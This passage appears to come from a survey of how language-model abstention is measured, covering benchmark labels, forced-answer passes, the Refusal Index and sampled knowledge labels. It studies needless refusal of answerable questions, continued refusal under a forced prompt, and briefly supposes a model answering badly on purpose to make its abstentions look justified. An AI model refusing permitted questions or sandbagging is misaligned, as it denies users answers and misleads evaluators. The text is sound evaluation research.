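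The best-known finding is that training for reasoning made abstention worse. Recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill, which was built on it, and from 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1, which was built on Qwen. But both reasoning models were more accurate than the originals on answerable questions.

In one of the failures, s1.1 was given a maths problem about how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, but the text giving the ladder's length was missing. Its reasoning mentioned the missing length, but it then tried several lengths to see which would match one of the options, and picked an option anyway.

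The evidence for a general effect of reasoning is weaker than the headline suggests, because the large drops come from only two pairs of models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's. The team also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models, at successive stages of training. The final stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers, lowered average recall by only one or two points.

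#### Newer models

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, ran three models released in late 2025 on one dataset per scenario. They kept the benchmark's judge and a sampling temperature of 0.8. The table gives abstention recall, then precision, in percent.

| Dataset | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Known Unknowns | 100 / 88.5 | 95.7 / 91.7 | 82.6 / 86.4 |
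| BBQ | 100 / 78.5 | 84.3 / 87.8 | 96.1 / 98.0 |
| FreshQA | 73.2 / 77.4 | 35.7 / 76.9 | 19.6 / 100 |
| UMWP (altered maths problems) | 62.3 / 100 | 67.9 / 100 | 62.3 / 100 |
| QAQA | 55.6 / 83.3 | 59.3 / 74.4 | 66.7 / 87.8 |
| KUQ, controversial questions | 85.7 / 100 | 92.9 / 92.9 | 100 / 100 |

The models still answered roughly a third or more of the altered maths problems and of the questions with false premises. But some of these figures appear to come from very few questions. On the controversial questions, the three recalls match 12, 13 and 14 abstentions out of 14, so one different reply would change recall by 7 points. The model that Pan, Zhao and colleagues trained has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.9 on those questions in this comparison, but 76.2 on the same dataset in their main results.

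Instructions also strongly affect how often a model abstains. In Liu and colleagues' test, where the prompt invited the model to say "I don't know", the much smaller Qwen3-14B abstained on 82% of the unanswerable problems from UMWP. The Meta team found that a system prompt describing when to decline raised recall without much loss of precision. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports a larger effect on questions with altered images or text. On unanswerable questions derived from MMMU, a university-level test with images, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% with a standard prompt and 41.7% with a prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers.

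### The Abstain-QA matrix

*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) introduces Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test of 2,900 questions. The questions come from MMLU, from a set of facts about well-known and obscure entities, and from a new set about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of South India. Half of the questions are unanswerable because the researchers replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one. Each question has a fifth option, "I Don't Know/None of the above".

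Their confusion matrix treats answering as the positive class. The letters in brackets are the counts from the first section, where B is the number of abstentions on answerable questions that the model would have got right, and D is the number on answerable questions it would have got wrong.

| Model's response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | True positive (A) | Impossible |
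| Wrong answer | False positive (C) | False positive (E) |
| Abstention | False negative (B + D) | True negative (F) |

Because answering is the positive class, the matrix's precision is A / (A + C + E), the share of the model's answers that were correct. Abstention precision under the same labels is F / (B + D + F). One can rise while the other falls, so readers comparing papers need to check which one a table gives.

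The matrix puts B and D in one cell and calls everything in it an error. The published results make it possible to estimate what that hides. With a standard prompt, GPT-4 Turbo answered 48.0% of the answerable Carnatic questions correctly. With a prompt warning it about the consequences of wrong answers, it answered 42.6% correctly. Its abstention rates and the equal split between the two kinds of question imply the rest:

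| GPT-4 Turbo on answerable Carnatic questions | Standard prompt | Prompt with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Wrong | 44.2% | 40.2% |
| Abstained | 7.8% | 17.2% |

The warning added abstentions on 9.4% of the answerable questions. Correct answers fell by 5.4 points and wrong answers by 4.0, so about two in five of the extra abstentions seem to have replaced a wrong answer. The matrix counts all the extra abstentions as false negatives. The two-in-five figure is only an estimate, because it uses net changes between two runs, and some questions may have gone from an abstention to an answer.

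A separate problem is that a model may choose the fifth option either because it has solved the question by ruling out the other four or because it has never heard of the subject. The two replies are identical, and on an unanswerable question the matrix counts both as correct.

### Precision depends on the mix of questions

Abstention precision under a question-based label also depends on how many unanswerable questions the test contains. Let s be the share of unanswerable questions, r the rate at which the model abstains on them, and f the rate at which it abstains on answerable ones. Then

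precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

With the warning, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 50.8% of the unanswerable Carnatic questions and 17.2% of the answerable ones. If these rates stay fixed and only the mix changes, precision varies widely:

| Share of questions that are unanswerable | Abstention precision |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 32.4% | 59% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 13% |

Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions because this is convenient for comparing models, but the proportions in real use may differ. Wu and colleagues asked 50 people to write questions for a household robot and judged that 32.4% of the 500 questions lacked information needed for an answer. Their benchmark nevertheless has 1,636 questions of each kind. For a model with the rates above, precision would be 16 points higher on that benchmark than on a set in which 32.4%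 of the questions were unanswerable.

Recall and the rate of needless abstention don't depend on s, so they transfer better between tests. But they do depend on which unanswerable questions a test contains. In the Inspect Evals run, recall was 91% on BIG-Bench Known Unknowns and 37% on MediQ. Recall would be 86% on a test with nine unanswerable questions from Known Unknowns for every one from MediQ, and 42% with those proportions reversed.

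Scores reported under the same benchmark name therefore aren't always comparable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), for instance, took 100 questions from each of 18 AbstentionBench datasets, grouped them into four scenarios and replaced the judge with a newer Qwen model.

### Where the labels are wrong

#### Altered questions that still have an answer

A question can remain answerable after information is removed from it. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) audits AbstentionBench's labels and finds that the altered MediQ questions keep the first sentence of the patient's description and the original answer options. Many can still be answered from basic medical terminology or from the options alone. The audit flags 32.5% of the MediQ items as suspicious, because a model that answers one of them correctly loses credit for not abstaining.

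If the same proportion applies to the items labelled for abstention, a model that behaved perfectly would have a recall of about 67% on them. Many models had near-zero recall on MediQ, so label errors explain only part of their poor performance.

The audit flagged 15.2% of another subset, where the prompt explicitly lets the model use prior knowledge. It also found that the output format required for MoralChoice does not allow the model to abstain. In both cases the prompt contradicts the label, and a model that follows its instructions scores worse.

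Test designers can catch some of these errors before release. For *Knowing When Not to Answer*, two AI models tried to answer each altered question. The designers discarded a question if both models could answer it and justify their answers, and people reviewed it if the models disagreed. The filtering removed 12% of the questions in one half of the benchmark and 17% in the other.

Three annotators also checked a sample of 200 questions from each half. The human check matters because, as the researchers acknowledge, the filtering models came from the same family as models they later tested. If both filtering models miss a valid answer, they may both label the question unanswerable, and a stronger model that finds the answer will lose credit.

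#### Questions that acquire an answer

Some labels are correct when written but become wrong later. The 2050 Olympics will eventually have a host, and mathematicians or AI systems may solve problems that a dataset lists as unsolved. A model that had solved such a problem itself would be marked as failing to abstain. A false premise can also become true, for example if Netflix buys the rights to *Game of Thrones*.

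Whether a label is right can depend on the model being tested, most visibly with FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current affairs. AbstentionBench compares FreshQA's versions from 28 October and 18 December 2024, and labels a question as one where a model should abstain if the answer changed in between. The Meta team chose the second date because it fell after the training cutoff of every model they tested. A model with a later cutoff may know the new answer, as with Feng and colleagues' election questions, and so have no need to abstain.

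This could also explain the low recall of some newer models on FreshQA. Pan, Zhao and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's 35.7% recall to overconfidence. But across the three models they tested, recall fell as accuracy on the answerable questions rose, from 73.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest accuracy (63.6%), to 19.6% for Gemini 3, which had the highest (81.8%). If the researchers used the default files from 2024, some of the answers counted as failures to abstain were probably correct and up to date. The Inspect Evals documentation explains how to choose dates on either side of a model's cutoff, but the default is still the 2024 pair.

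#### Questions on which people disagree

People don't always agree with the labels either. When people took Wu and colleagues' robot test, they abstained on 91% of the questions labelled for abstention. The rate was 99% where the information was unavailable, but only 75% where the answer depended on preference, as with "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" Some of those who answered may have been careless, but many people would consider "yes" a good reply. The best model in the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 15% of the preference questions. Its score would look somewhat better if the test counted only questions on which people agree.

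Ambiguous questions often cause disagreement, because several answers may be defensible. *AbstentionBench* leaves out the SituatedQA questions whose answers depend on the date, because the Meta team considered such questions answerable in more than one way. *Knowing When Not to Answer* treats such questions as unanswerable. When one reading is much more likely than the others, answering may serve the user better than abstaining, but a yes-or-no label can't record how likely each reading is.

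#### Corrected premises and other borderline replies

Even when a question is labeled correctly, the evaluator has to decide whether the reply was an abstention. The prompt for AbstentionBench's judge gives the example question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" and counts the reply "Leopards don't have wings" as an abstention. When Qwen 2.5 was asked about *Game of Thrones* on Netflix, it replied that there were no plans to move the series there and said where it was available. The paper presents this as a successful abstention, although the user got the information they wanted.

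A stricter definition of abstention would give a different result. *Knowing When Not to Answer* identifies abstentions by searching for a list of phrases. Under such a rule, "There is no teddy bear on the bed" would count as an answer unless the list happened to cover it. Recall on false-premise questions therefore partly depends on how the evaluator classifies corrections. The choice of evaluator can also make a large difference for other replies. For one model, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that a language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for declared abstentions counted 1%.

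Agreement between human raters doesn't rule out the problem. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters applied the same mistaken rule and marked as incorrect many replies that only asked for missing information. A later, AI-assisted review covered 468 replies containing clarifying or refusing language and changed 247 of them to abstentions. Of those, 238 were replies to underspecified prompts, where asking for the missing detail was the right response, so the original coding had hidden many warranted abstentions.

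*Just Ask Jev* (2026), an audit of 24 benchmarks, also lists AbstentionBench among eight with defects that change the yes-or-no label. It attributes AbstentionBench's defect to the judge.

### The case for fixed labels

Despite these errors, question-based labels have advantages that are hard to get any other way. Because every model gets the same labels, a difference in recall between two models can't come from a difference in their labels. The labels also don't depend on how well a model answers. If retraining makes a model worse at algebra, the solvable algebra problems still count as solvable, and any new abstentions on them lower its score.

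The labels are most reliable for questions that have no answer. Any definite answer to the ⊗ problem is unfounded, however capable the model is, so it doesn't matter what answer the model withheld. Matched pairs, such as the same maths problem with and without a necessary condition, add a further check. A model that solves the complete version and declines the incomplete one probably declined because the condition was missing, whereas a model that declines both may just be declining hard problems.

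Fixed labels can also be corrected once for everyone. The auditors of the MediQ questions could inspect each item without seeing any model's answers, and a corrected version would make the scores of all models tested on it more accurate.

Although a model can't alter the labels, its developer can train it on similar examples once the questions are published. The Tülu 3 training data included the training portion of CoCoNot, and AbstentionBench contains questions from the same dataset. The Meta team acknowledges that this may have affected the Tülu 3 results. A private test set would reduce the risk, but AbstentionBench doesn't have one.

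## Forcing an answer to the questions a model declined

An evaluator who wants to know what name a model would have given for the mayor of Viborg can ask again and insist on an answer. This produces a model-relative label and supplies the two counts, B and D, that a single run leaves unknown.

### The two-pass procedure

The evaluator needs a set of answerable questions with an answer key, and then takes four steps:

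1. Ask the model every question with a prompt that allows it to abstain, and sort the replies into right, wrong and declined.
2. Ask the declined questions again with a prompt that forbids abstaining.
3. Grade these forced answers against the same answer key.
4. Count the questions in each of the four cells below.

Suppose a model declines 300 of 1,000 questions and gets 280 of the other 700 wrong. When it has to answer the 300 it declined, it gets 240 wrong.

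| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first pass | 420 (A) | 280 (C) | 700 |
| Declined, then forced | 60 (B) | 240 (D) | 300 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The model declined 300 questions and would have gotten 240 of them wrong, so its abstention precision is 80%. It would get 520 questions wrong if it answered every question, so its recall is 240/520, or 46%. It declined 60 of the 480 questions it could answer correctly, so its rate of needless abstention is 12.5%.

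The bottom row shows that the model would get 48% of the questions right if it could never abstain. Statisticians otherwise have to estimate this counterfactual score. It also gives a baseline, since a model that declined 300 questions at random would have an average precision of 52%, so this model chose its abstentions much better than chance.

*I-CALM* (2026) uses the same two passes and also asks for the model's confidence in each forced answer. It treats the decision to abstain as a classifier that predicts whether the forced answer will be wrong. One of its measures is correct answer retention, the share of correct answers from both passes that the model gave in the first. In the example this is 420/480, or 87.5%, which is 100% minus the rate of needless abstention. The paper argues for a second pass because a model can lower the error rate among its visible answers just by refusing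 more often.

The result also depends on which replies count as declined in step 1. With the model in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* for which two rules gave such different results, the forced pass would be twenty times longer under one rule than under the other.

### The Refusal Index

Precision and recall both change when a prompt makes a model more cautious, even if the model gets no better at choosing which questions to decline. Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index to measure only how well a model chooses. It is a rank correlation between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong. The index is 1 if both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

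One refusal and one forced answer aren't enough to estimate either probability, so Pan and colleagues infer the correlation from the four counts. They assume that every question has a hidden refusal score and a hidden error score, which follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ across questions. The model refuses when the refusal score is above one cut-off and is wrong when the error score is above another. The cut-offs are set to match the totals, which are 30% declined and 52% wrong in the example. If ρ were 0, then 30% × 52%, or 15.6%, of the questions would be both declined and wrong. The actual share is 24%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.59. The formula (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2) converts this into a rank correlation of 0.57.

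Under the same assumptions, we can work out what would happen if a more cautious prompt made this model decline 600 questions:

| | 300 declined | 600 declined |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention precision | 80% | 68% |
| Abstention recall | 46% | 78% |
| Needless abstention | 12.5% | 40% |
| Refusal Index | 0.57 | 0.57 |

#### Two meanings of "error"

The formal definition of the index doesn't match how the paper calculates it. The definition counts any output other than the correct answer as an error, including a refusal, so refusing a question makes an error on it more likely by definition.

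A model might have a 50% chance of getting any question right if it had to answer, yet refuse 10% of questions on some topics and 60% on others for no good reason. If refusals count as errors, its error probabilities are 55% and 80%. These rise with the refusal rates, so the index would be a perfect 1. The calculation from the four counts uses forced answers instead, so it would correctly come out near 0.

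The published scores come from the calculation, so they measure whether models tend to refuse the questions they get wrong when forced to answer. But a researcher who followed the definition literally would let the model abstain and count both refusals and wrong answers as errors, which would give misleadingly good results for almost any model that refuses.

#### What the experiments found

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on five datasets. The main one was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They wrote four first-pass prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. Each contained ten worked examples, of which between none and six showed a refusal. The forced prompt had ten examples with real answers and an instruction always to answer. Here are five of the models on SimpleQA:

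| Model | Answered correctly | Declined | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 41% | 0.12 |

The two Claude models had the highest scores of the 16 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the lowest. Accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index between models.

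The evidence that the index is stable across refusal rates is good but weaker than it first appears. The paper gives a breakdown for five of the models. Across the four prompts, the standard deviation of the index averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 19% for accuracy on attempted questions and 22% for the F-score, which combines that accuracy with accuracy on all questions. The index changed by an average of only 7% between the least and most cautious prompts, but that average combines increases and decreases, ranging from −19% for one model to +42% for Gemma-3-12B. Gemma's results also look unreliable because its index on SimpleQA (0.25) lies outside its own 95% confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.19).

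Checking whether ρ stays the same when the refusal rate changes also tests the bell-curve assumption. It is a much better test than comparing how well the bell curve and other distributions fit the four counts, which Pan and colleagues did. Once the totals are fixed, only one count is free to vary, and a distribution with one adjustable parameter can usually match it exactly.

They then compared the index with a method that needs far more samples. They asked each model every SimpleQA question 100 times, recorded how often it answered, and measured how well this frequency separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, this measure had an 85% correlation with the index, so two passes give much of the information that 100 samples would. This supports the way the index infers refusal probabilities from single refusals. The comparison doesn't test whether the forced answers are the ones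 the model withheld.

The Refusal Index needs about 25% more questions than simpler scores to be equally stable. Its ranking of models also varied across eight test settings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.47, where 1 is perfect and random scores get 0.25, while the F-score reached 0.90. But most of the F-score's consistency came from accuracy and refusal rates, which are themselves consistent. After Pan and colleagues removed both effects, the F-score fell to 0.39 and the index scored 0.49.

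### Does offering "I don't know" change the answer?

The two-pass procedure assumes that forbidding abstention reveals a model's answer without changing it. Several studies from 2026 tested models on the same questions with and without an option to abstain, which shows how much the answers change.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers at Google DeepMind gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, rewritten with four options each. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. When the researchers added a fifth option for abstaining, GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%.

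If GPT-4o would otherwise have kept its original answers, about 229 of its 566 abstentions replaced a wrong answer and 337 replaced a right one. That is an abstention precision of 40%, only slightly above the 36% expected from abstaining at random. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the model that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

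But with the fifth option present, GPT-4o gave its original answer the highest probability among the four real options on only 82.0% of the questions. GPT-4o ran without sampling, so the change of prompt probably explains most of the changes on the other 18%. The probabilities it gave the real options also shifted more on questions it declined than on those it answered. If all 180 changes were on the 566 questions it declined, its original answer would differ from the one it withheld on 32% of them.

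The same researchers also got withheld answers from Gemma 3 27B without changing the prompt, by adding a vector to its internal activations that made it more or less confident. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the least confident setting to 7.0% at the most confident, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The extra answers must therefore have been right about 51% of the time, so many of the abstentions at the least confident setting were needless. The vector might also have changed some of the answers, but at least this method doesn't require telling the model that it must answer.

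Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, found much more switching in four small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks, then added "I don't know" at a random position among the options and asked again. The models rarely picked it. On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to a different real option.

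One proposal is to treat any change of answer as an abstention. Its measure of success is composite risk, the share of questions on which the model either gave a wrong answer or abstained after originally being right, which is (B + C) divided by all questions. Under this rule, composite risk fell from 40% to 29%. The reported averages imply that about 29% of answers changed, and that 68% of those had originally been wrong. Some answers may have changed because the inserted option moved the others to new positions.

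Offering "I don't know" as an option changed many individual answers, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The models were right on 59.8% of the questions originally and on 61.0% of those they answered when the option was available. If forced answers behave similarly, the four totals from a two-pass test are more trustworthy than the label on any single question.

Training a model to abstain changes its answers more systematically. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters before and after TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions in between. The prompts were nearly identical, but the one used after training told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The paper separates two reasons the trained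 models made fewer errors. They withheld wrong answers, and they correctly answered some questions they had previously got wrong.

Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the original model had got wrong an average of 84% of the questions the trained model declined. This is the abstention precision with the original as the reference model. But the trained model also answered better, with a net gain of right answers equal to 5% of the questions it answered. If it would have been right on some declined questions that the original got wrong, 84% is too high. Zhang and colleagues note that the trained model produces no candidate answer when it declines, and they left the declined questions unanswered.

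### Is the forced answer the one the model withheld?

To check whether their prompts affected accuracy, Pan and colleagues compared pairs of prompts on the questions the model answered under both. The answers were either both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. This figure could be high even if the prompts changed which questions the model got right, because a model with low accuracy will often be wrong under both. Gemma-3-12B got 6% of the questions it attempted right, and two unrelated sets of answers with that accuracy would be both right or both wrong 89% of the time. The check also leaves out the questions the model declined, where its answers are probably least stable.

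If even 30 of the 240 wrong forced answers in the worked example replaced drafts that were right, the true precision is 70%, not 80%, and the true rate of needless abstention is 17.6%, not 12.5%.

Chance also affects the forced answers, because Pan and colleagues sampled each one at a temperature of 0.7, so asking again could produce a different answer. In the worked example, the model might have a 20% chance of being right on every declined question, or it might answer 60 of them correctly every time and the rest never. Both would give about 60 right forced answers. A second forced pass would distinguish the two cases, since the model would repeat about 12 of its 60 right answers in the first and all 60 in the second. With 300 declined questions, the margin of error on precision is about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the totals are fairly reliable even though the individual labels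 may not be.

#### Continued refusal and low effort

Some models still refuse when told to answer. Pan and colleagues grade these replies as wrong, and say that most models rarely refuse with their forced prompt. But this rule makes the abstentions look better, so a model that refused every question in both passes would have a precision of 100%. Suppose 50 of the 240 wrong answers in the example were second refusals. The model then gave 190 wrong answers and 60 right ones, and precision could be from 63% to 80%, depending on how many of the other 50 questions it would have answered wrongly. Evaluators should report such refusals separately.

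A model can also refuse by giving a placeholder such as "[person]", which the grading prompt used by Zhang and colleagues counts as a wrong answer. Their grader was strict in general. On 300 outputs also judged by people, it rejected 25 answers that people considered correct and accepted only one that they did not. In a forced pass, each correct answer that the grader rejects makes a needless abstention look warranted.

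Low effort would have the same effect. A model that has to answer might give the first plausible name, although it could have found the right one by reasoning longer. It might even answer badly on purpose, which would make its abstentions look justified. Both of Pan and colleagues' published prompts ask the model to reason first, but it may still reason harder in one pass than in the other.

An evaluator could compare the length of the reasoning in the two passes, and could also run the forced prompt on questions that the model answered in the first pass. If accuracy drops on those questions, the forced answers probably also understate how well the model could have done on the questions it declined. If the model reasons longer when it has to answer, the forced answers could overstate this, because the model could find answers that it didn't have when it declined.

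#### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice tests make abstentions look worse. With four options, a model that knows nothing about the questions it declines will get about a quarter of them right when forced to answer, so the precision of its abstentions will be about 75% even if every one was sensible.

Evaluators can correct for lucky guesses if they assume that a model that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any of the k options. The number of declined questions the model knew is then roughly the number of right forced answers minus the number of wrong ones divided by k − 1. For GPT-4o in the Google DeepMind study, that is 337 − 229/3, or about 261 of the 566 declined questions (46%).

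But some options were easy to rule out. One question asked who had received an engineering award, and "Golden Gate" was an option. If GPT-4o could rule out two options on every question, the estimate would be 337 − 229, or 108 questions (19%). The correction therefore depends heavily on how plausible the wrong options are. Questions without options mostly avoid the problem, although a model can still guess a year or a nationality correctly.

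Whether to correct for lucky guesses depends on the purpose. A lucky guess should count as right if the aim is to learn whether the abstention deprived the user of a right answer, but not if the aim is to learn what the model knows.

### Questions with no correct answer

The two-pass procedure can't label unanswerable questions, such as one about Caesar's thoughts, because there is no answer key to grade the forced answers against. Counting every forced answer to these questions as wrong would only repeat a label someone had already given the question, like the labels in *AbstentionBench*.

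Forced answers also cannot show which questions are unanswerable. A model may be wrong about the mayor of Viborg every time it is asked, just as it will never be right about Caesar's thoughts. Only someone who knows that Viborg had a mayor can distinguish the two cases.

Pan and colleagues had no correct answers to grade against in two of their five datasets. Both came from FaithEval, a benchmark that pairs each question with a text. In one set the text lacked the answer, and in the other it gave conflicting answers. They therefore mixed each set with an equal number of questions generated from Wikipedia. Across five models, the Refusal Index averaged 0.32 on the mixture with missing answers, 0.24 on the mixture with conflicting answers, and 0.48 on the Wikipedia questions alone. They conclude that models are worse at refusing when the text doesn't contain the truth.

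To fill the four cells for the mixtures, they presumably counted every answer to a FaithEval question as wrong. The index would then depend both on whether a model refuses those questions more often than the Wikipedia ones and on whether it refuses the Wikipedia questions it would get wrong. A model could get a low score by failing at either. Evaluators can avoid this by using forced answers only where an answer key exists and reporting the abstention rate on the unanswerable questions separately.

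## Labels made by sampling many answers

If a model gets a question right only some of the time, a single forced answer is unreliable evidence of whether it knows the answer. Developers often need a reliable label for every question, mostly to train a model to decline the ones it doesn't know. To get these labels, they usually ask each question many times and count the right answers.

### Expected accuracy and the knowledge threshold

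Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, give a formal definition of expected accuracy, the share of a model's sampled answers to one question that are correct. A model with fixed settings gives each possible response r to a question q with some probability p(r | q). If I(r) is 1 when r is correct and 0 when it isn't, then

expected accuracy of q = sum over all r of p(r | q) × I(r)

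Nobody can list every possible response, so evaluators draw n of them and use the share that is correct as an estimate. To get a yes-or-no label, they also need a knowledge threshold, the expected accuracy at or above which they call a question known. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model the question n times, with a prompt that gets it to answer.
2. Grade each answer against the answer key.
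3. Divide the number of right answers by n.
4. Label the question known if the result reaches the threshold, and unknown if it doesn't.

An abstention then counts as warranted if the question is unknown. If the model declines to answer during step 1, the evaluator has the same problem as when the model keeps refusing in a forced pass.

In principle the threshold should depend on how bad a wrong answer would be, as it does in Chow's rule. Researchers have chosen values ranging from 0.1 to 1.0. The lowest is from Yang and colleagues, whose work the next section covers.

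### The P(IK) labels of 2022

Later papers often trace this method to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. They trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they know the answer, and called this probability P(IK), for "I know".

To make training labels, they sampled 30 answers from the model for each question from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They sampled at temperature 1, which means the model chose each word at random according to its own probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. The prompt began with ten other trivia questions and their answers, so that the model would reply in a format that a simple string comparison could grade.

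The researchers didn't need a threshold for training. If 20 of the 30 answers to a question were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". They used a threshold only to evaluate the result, and usually set it at 0.5. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they sometimes lowered it to 0.25 because the model solved so few problems more than half the time. A maths problem with an expected accuracy of 30% could therefore count as known, while a trivia question with the same accuracy did not.

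Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard the question is. They compared two models with the same architecture and different training data. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the 650 questions that only A got right and 41% on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 41% and 48%, respectively. The predictions partly reflect what the individual model knows, but the gaps are only 5 and 7 points, and question difficulty probably accounts for much of the remaining variation in P(IK).

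An example credited to Owain Evans shows how the labels can mislead. Suppose the question asks for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, and so appears to know the answer. Drawing more answers estimates this success rate more precisely, but the model is still guessing.

### Ten right answers out of ten

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, drew ten answers to each question from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from 2023, at temperature 1. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, and called a question known only if all ten answers were right. They chose this threshold of 1.0, the strictest possible, for simplicity. The model seldom declined to answer on its own, so refusals were a minor problem.

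By this standard, 54.95% of the 11,313 TriviaQA test questions and 75.35% of the search queries in Natural Questions were unknown to the model.

Cheng and colleagues then tried several ways of getting the model to decline unknown questions. Their main measure is the truthful rate, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly plus the share where it declined an unknown question. The table shows four of their methods, and its last row gives values for a model that declines everything, calculated from the label shares. All figures are percentages of the test questions.

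| Method | Right answers, TriviaQA | Declined and unknown, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 61.47 |
| Fine-tuning on the labels | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 69.92 |
| Picking the best of ten replies with a scoring model | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 67.95 |
| Fine-tuning on the labels from every threshold | 27.36 | 48.55 | 75.91 | 72.30 |
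| Declining every question | 0 | 54.95 | 54.95 | 75.35 |

On TriviaQA every method beat a model that always declines, but on Natural Questions none did, including the two methods missing from the table. Cheng and colleagues take the Natural Questions results as a sign that learned abstention carries over to new kinds of question. That may well be true, but the truthful rate can't show it because three-quarters of the Natural Questions items are labelled unknown.

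The fine-tuned model in the second row declined 65% of the TriviaQA questions, with an abstention precision of 71% and a recall of 84%. It declined 43% of the questions labelled known. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, reduced this overcaution.

#### Moving the threshold

Cheng and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with other thresholds. As the threshold rose, more questions counted as unknown, and the trained model gave fewer right answers and declined more unknown questions. The truthful rate also kept rising, from 72.39% at a threshold of 0.5 to 77.89% at 1.0 in one of their preference-training set-ups. They conclude that a high threshold helps a model tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

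The test labels appear to change with the threshold. If they do, the truthful rate could rise even if the model's replies stayed the same. A right answer counts as truthful whatever the label, and an abstention counts if the question is labeled unknown. Raising the threshold relabels some known questions as unknown and never the reverse, so it can only add to the number of replies counted as truthful. Separating this effect from real learning would require scoring all the trained models with the same labels.

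Their last method combined the labels from ten thresholds and put a "confidence level" in front of each question, so that a user can make the model more or less cautious without retraining it. This is more useful than a fixed cut-off for anyone who knows how much harm a wrong answer would do.

#### Comparing models

Larger models know more, so the same threshold marks fewer questions as unknown to them. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly declined 46.19% of the questions, and the 70-billion-parameter model 22.68%. Cheng and colleagues say that neither this rate nor the rate of correct answers can be compared across models, because the labels differ.

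They compare truthful rates instead, which were 74.75% for the smaller model and 80.55% for the larger. This doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a model that answered every question would have a truthful rate equal to its accuracy, so the larger model gains simply by knowing more. Abstention precision was slightly lower for the larger model, at 68% against 71%, although it had fewer unknown questions to find.

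Llama-2-7b-chat's truthful rate fell from about 75% to 69% when it was trained on labels made from Mistral-7B's answers instead of its own, and to 62% with labels made from Baichuan2-7B's answers. Both sets of labels marked more questions as unknown, and the models trained on them declined too often. The drop therefore reflects both a different set of known questions and a larger number of refusals.

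### Categories and numbers instead of one cut-off

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions into four categories. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and questions generated from Wikidata, such as who founded Science of Mind. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each starting with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions. They took one answer per prompt at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question.

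The table gives each category's definition and its share of the questions. Gekhman and colleagues later fine-tuned the model on a natural mix of other questions, and the last column shows how often it then answered test questions from each category correctly.

| Category | Answers at temperature 0 | Answers at temperature 0.5 | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
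| HighlyKnown | All right | Any | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Any | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | Some right | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% | 1.8% |

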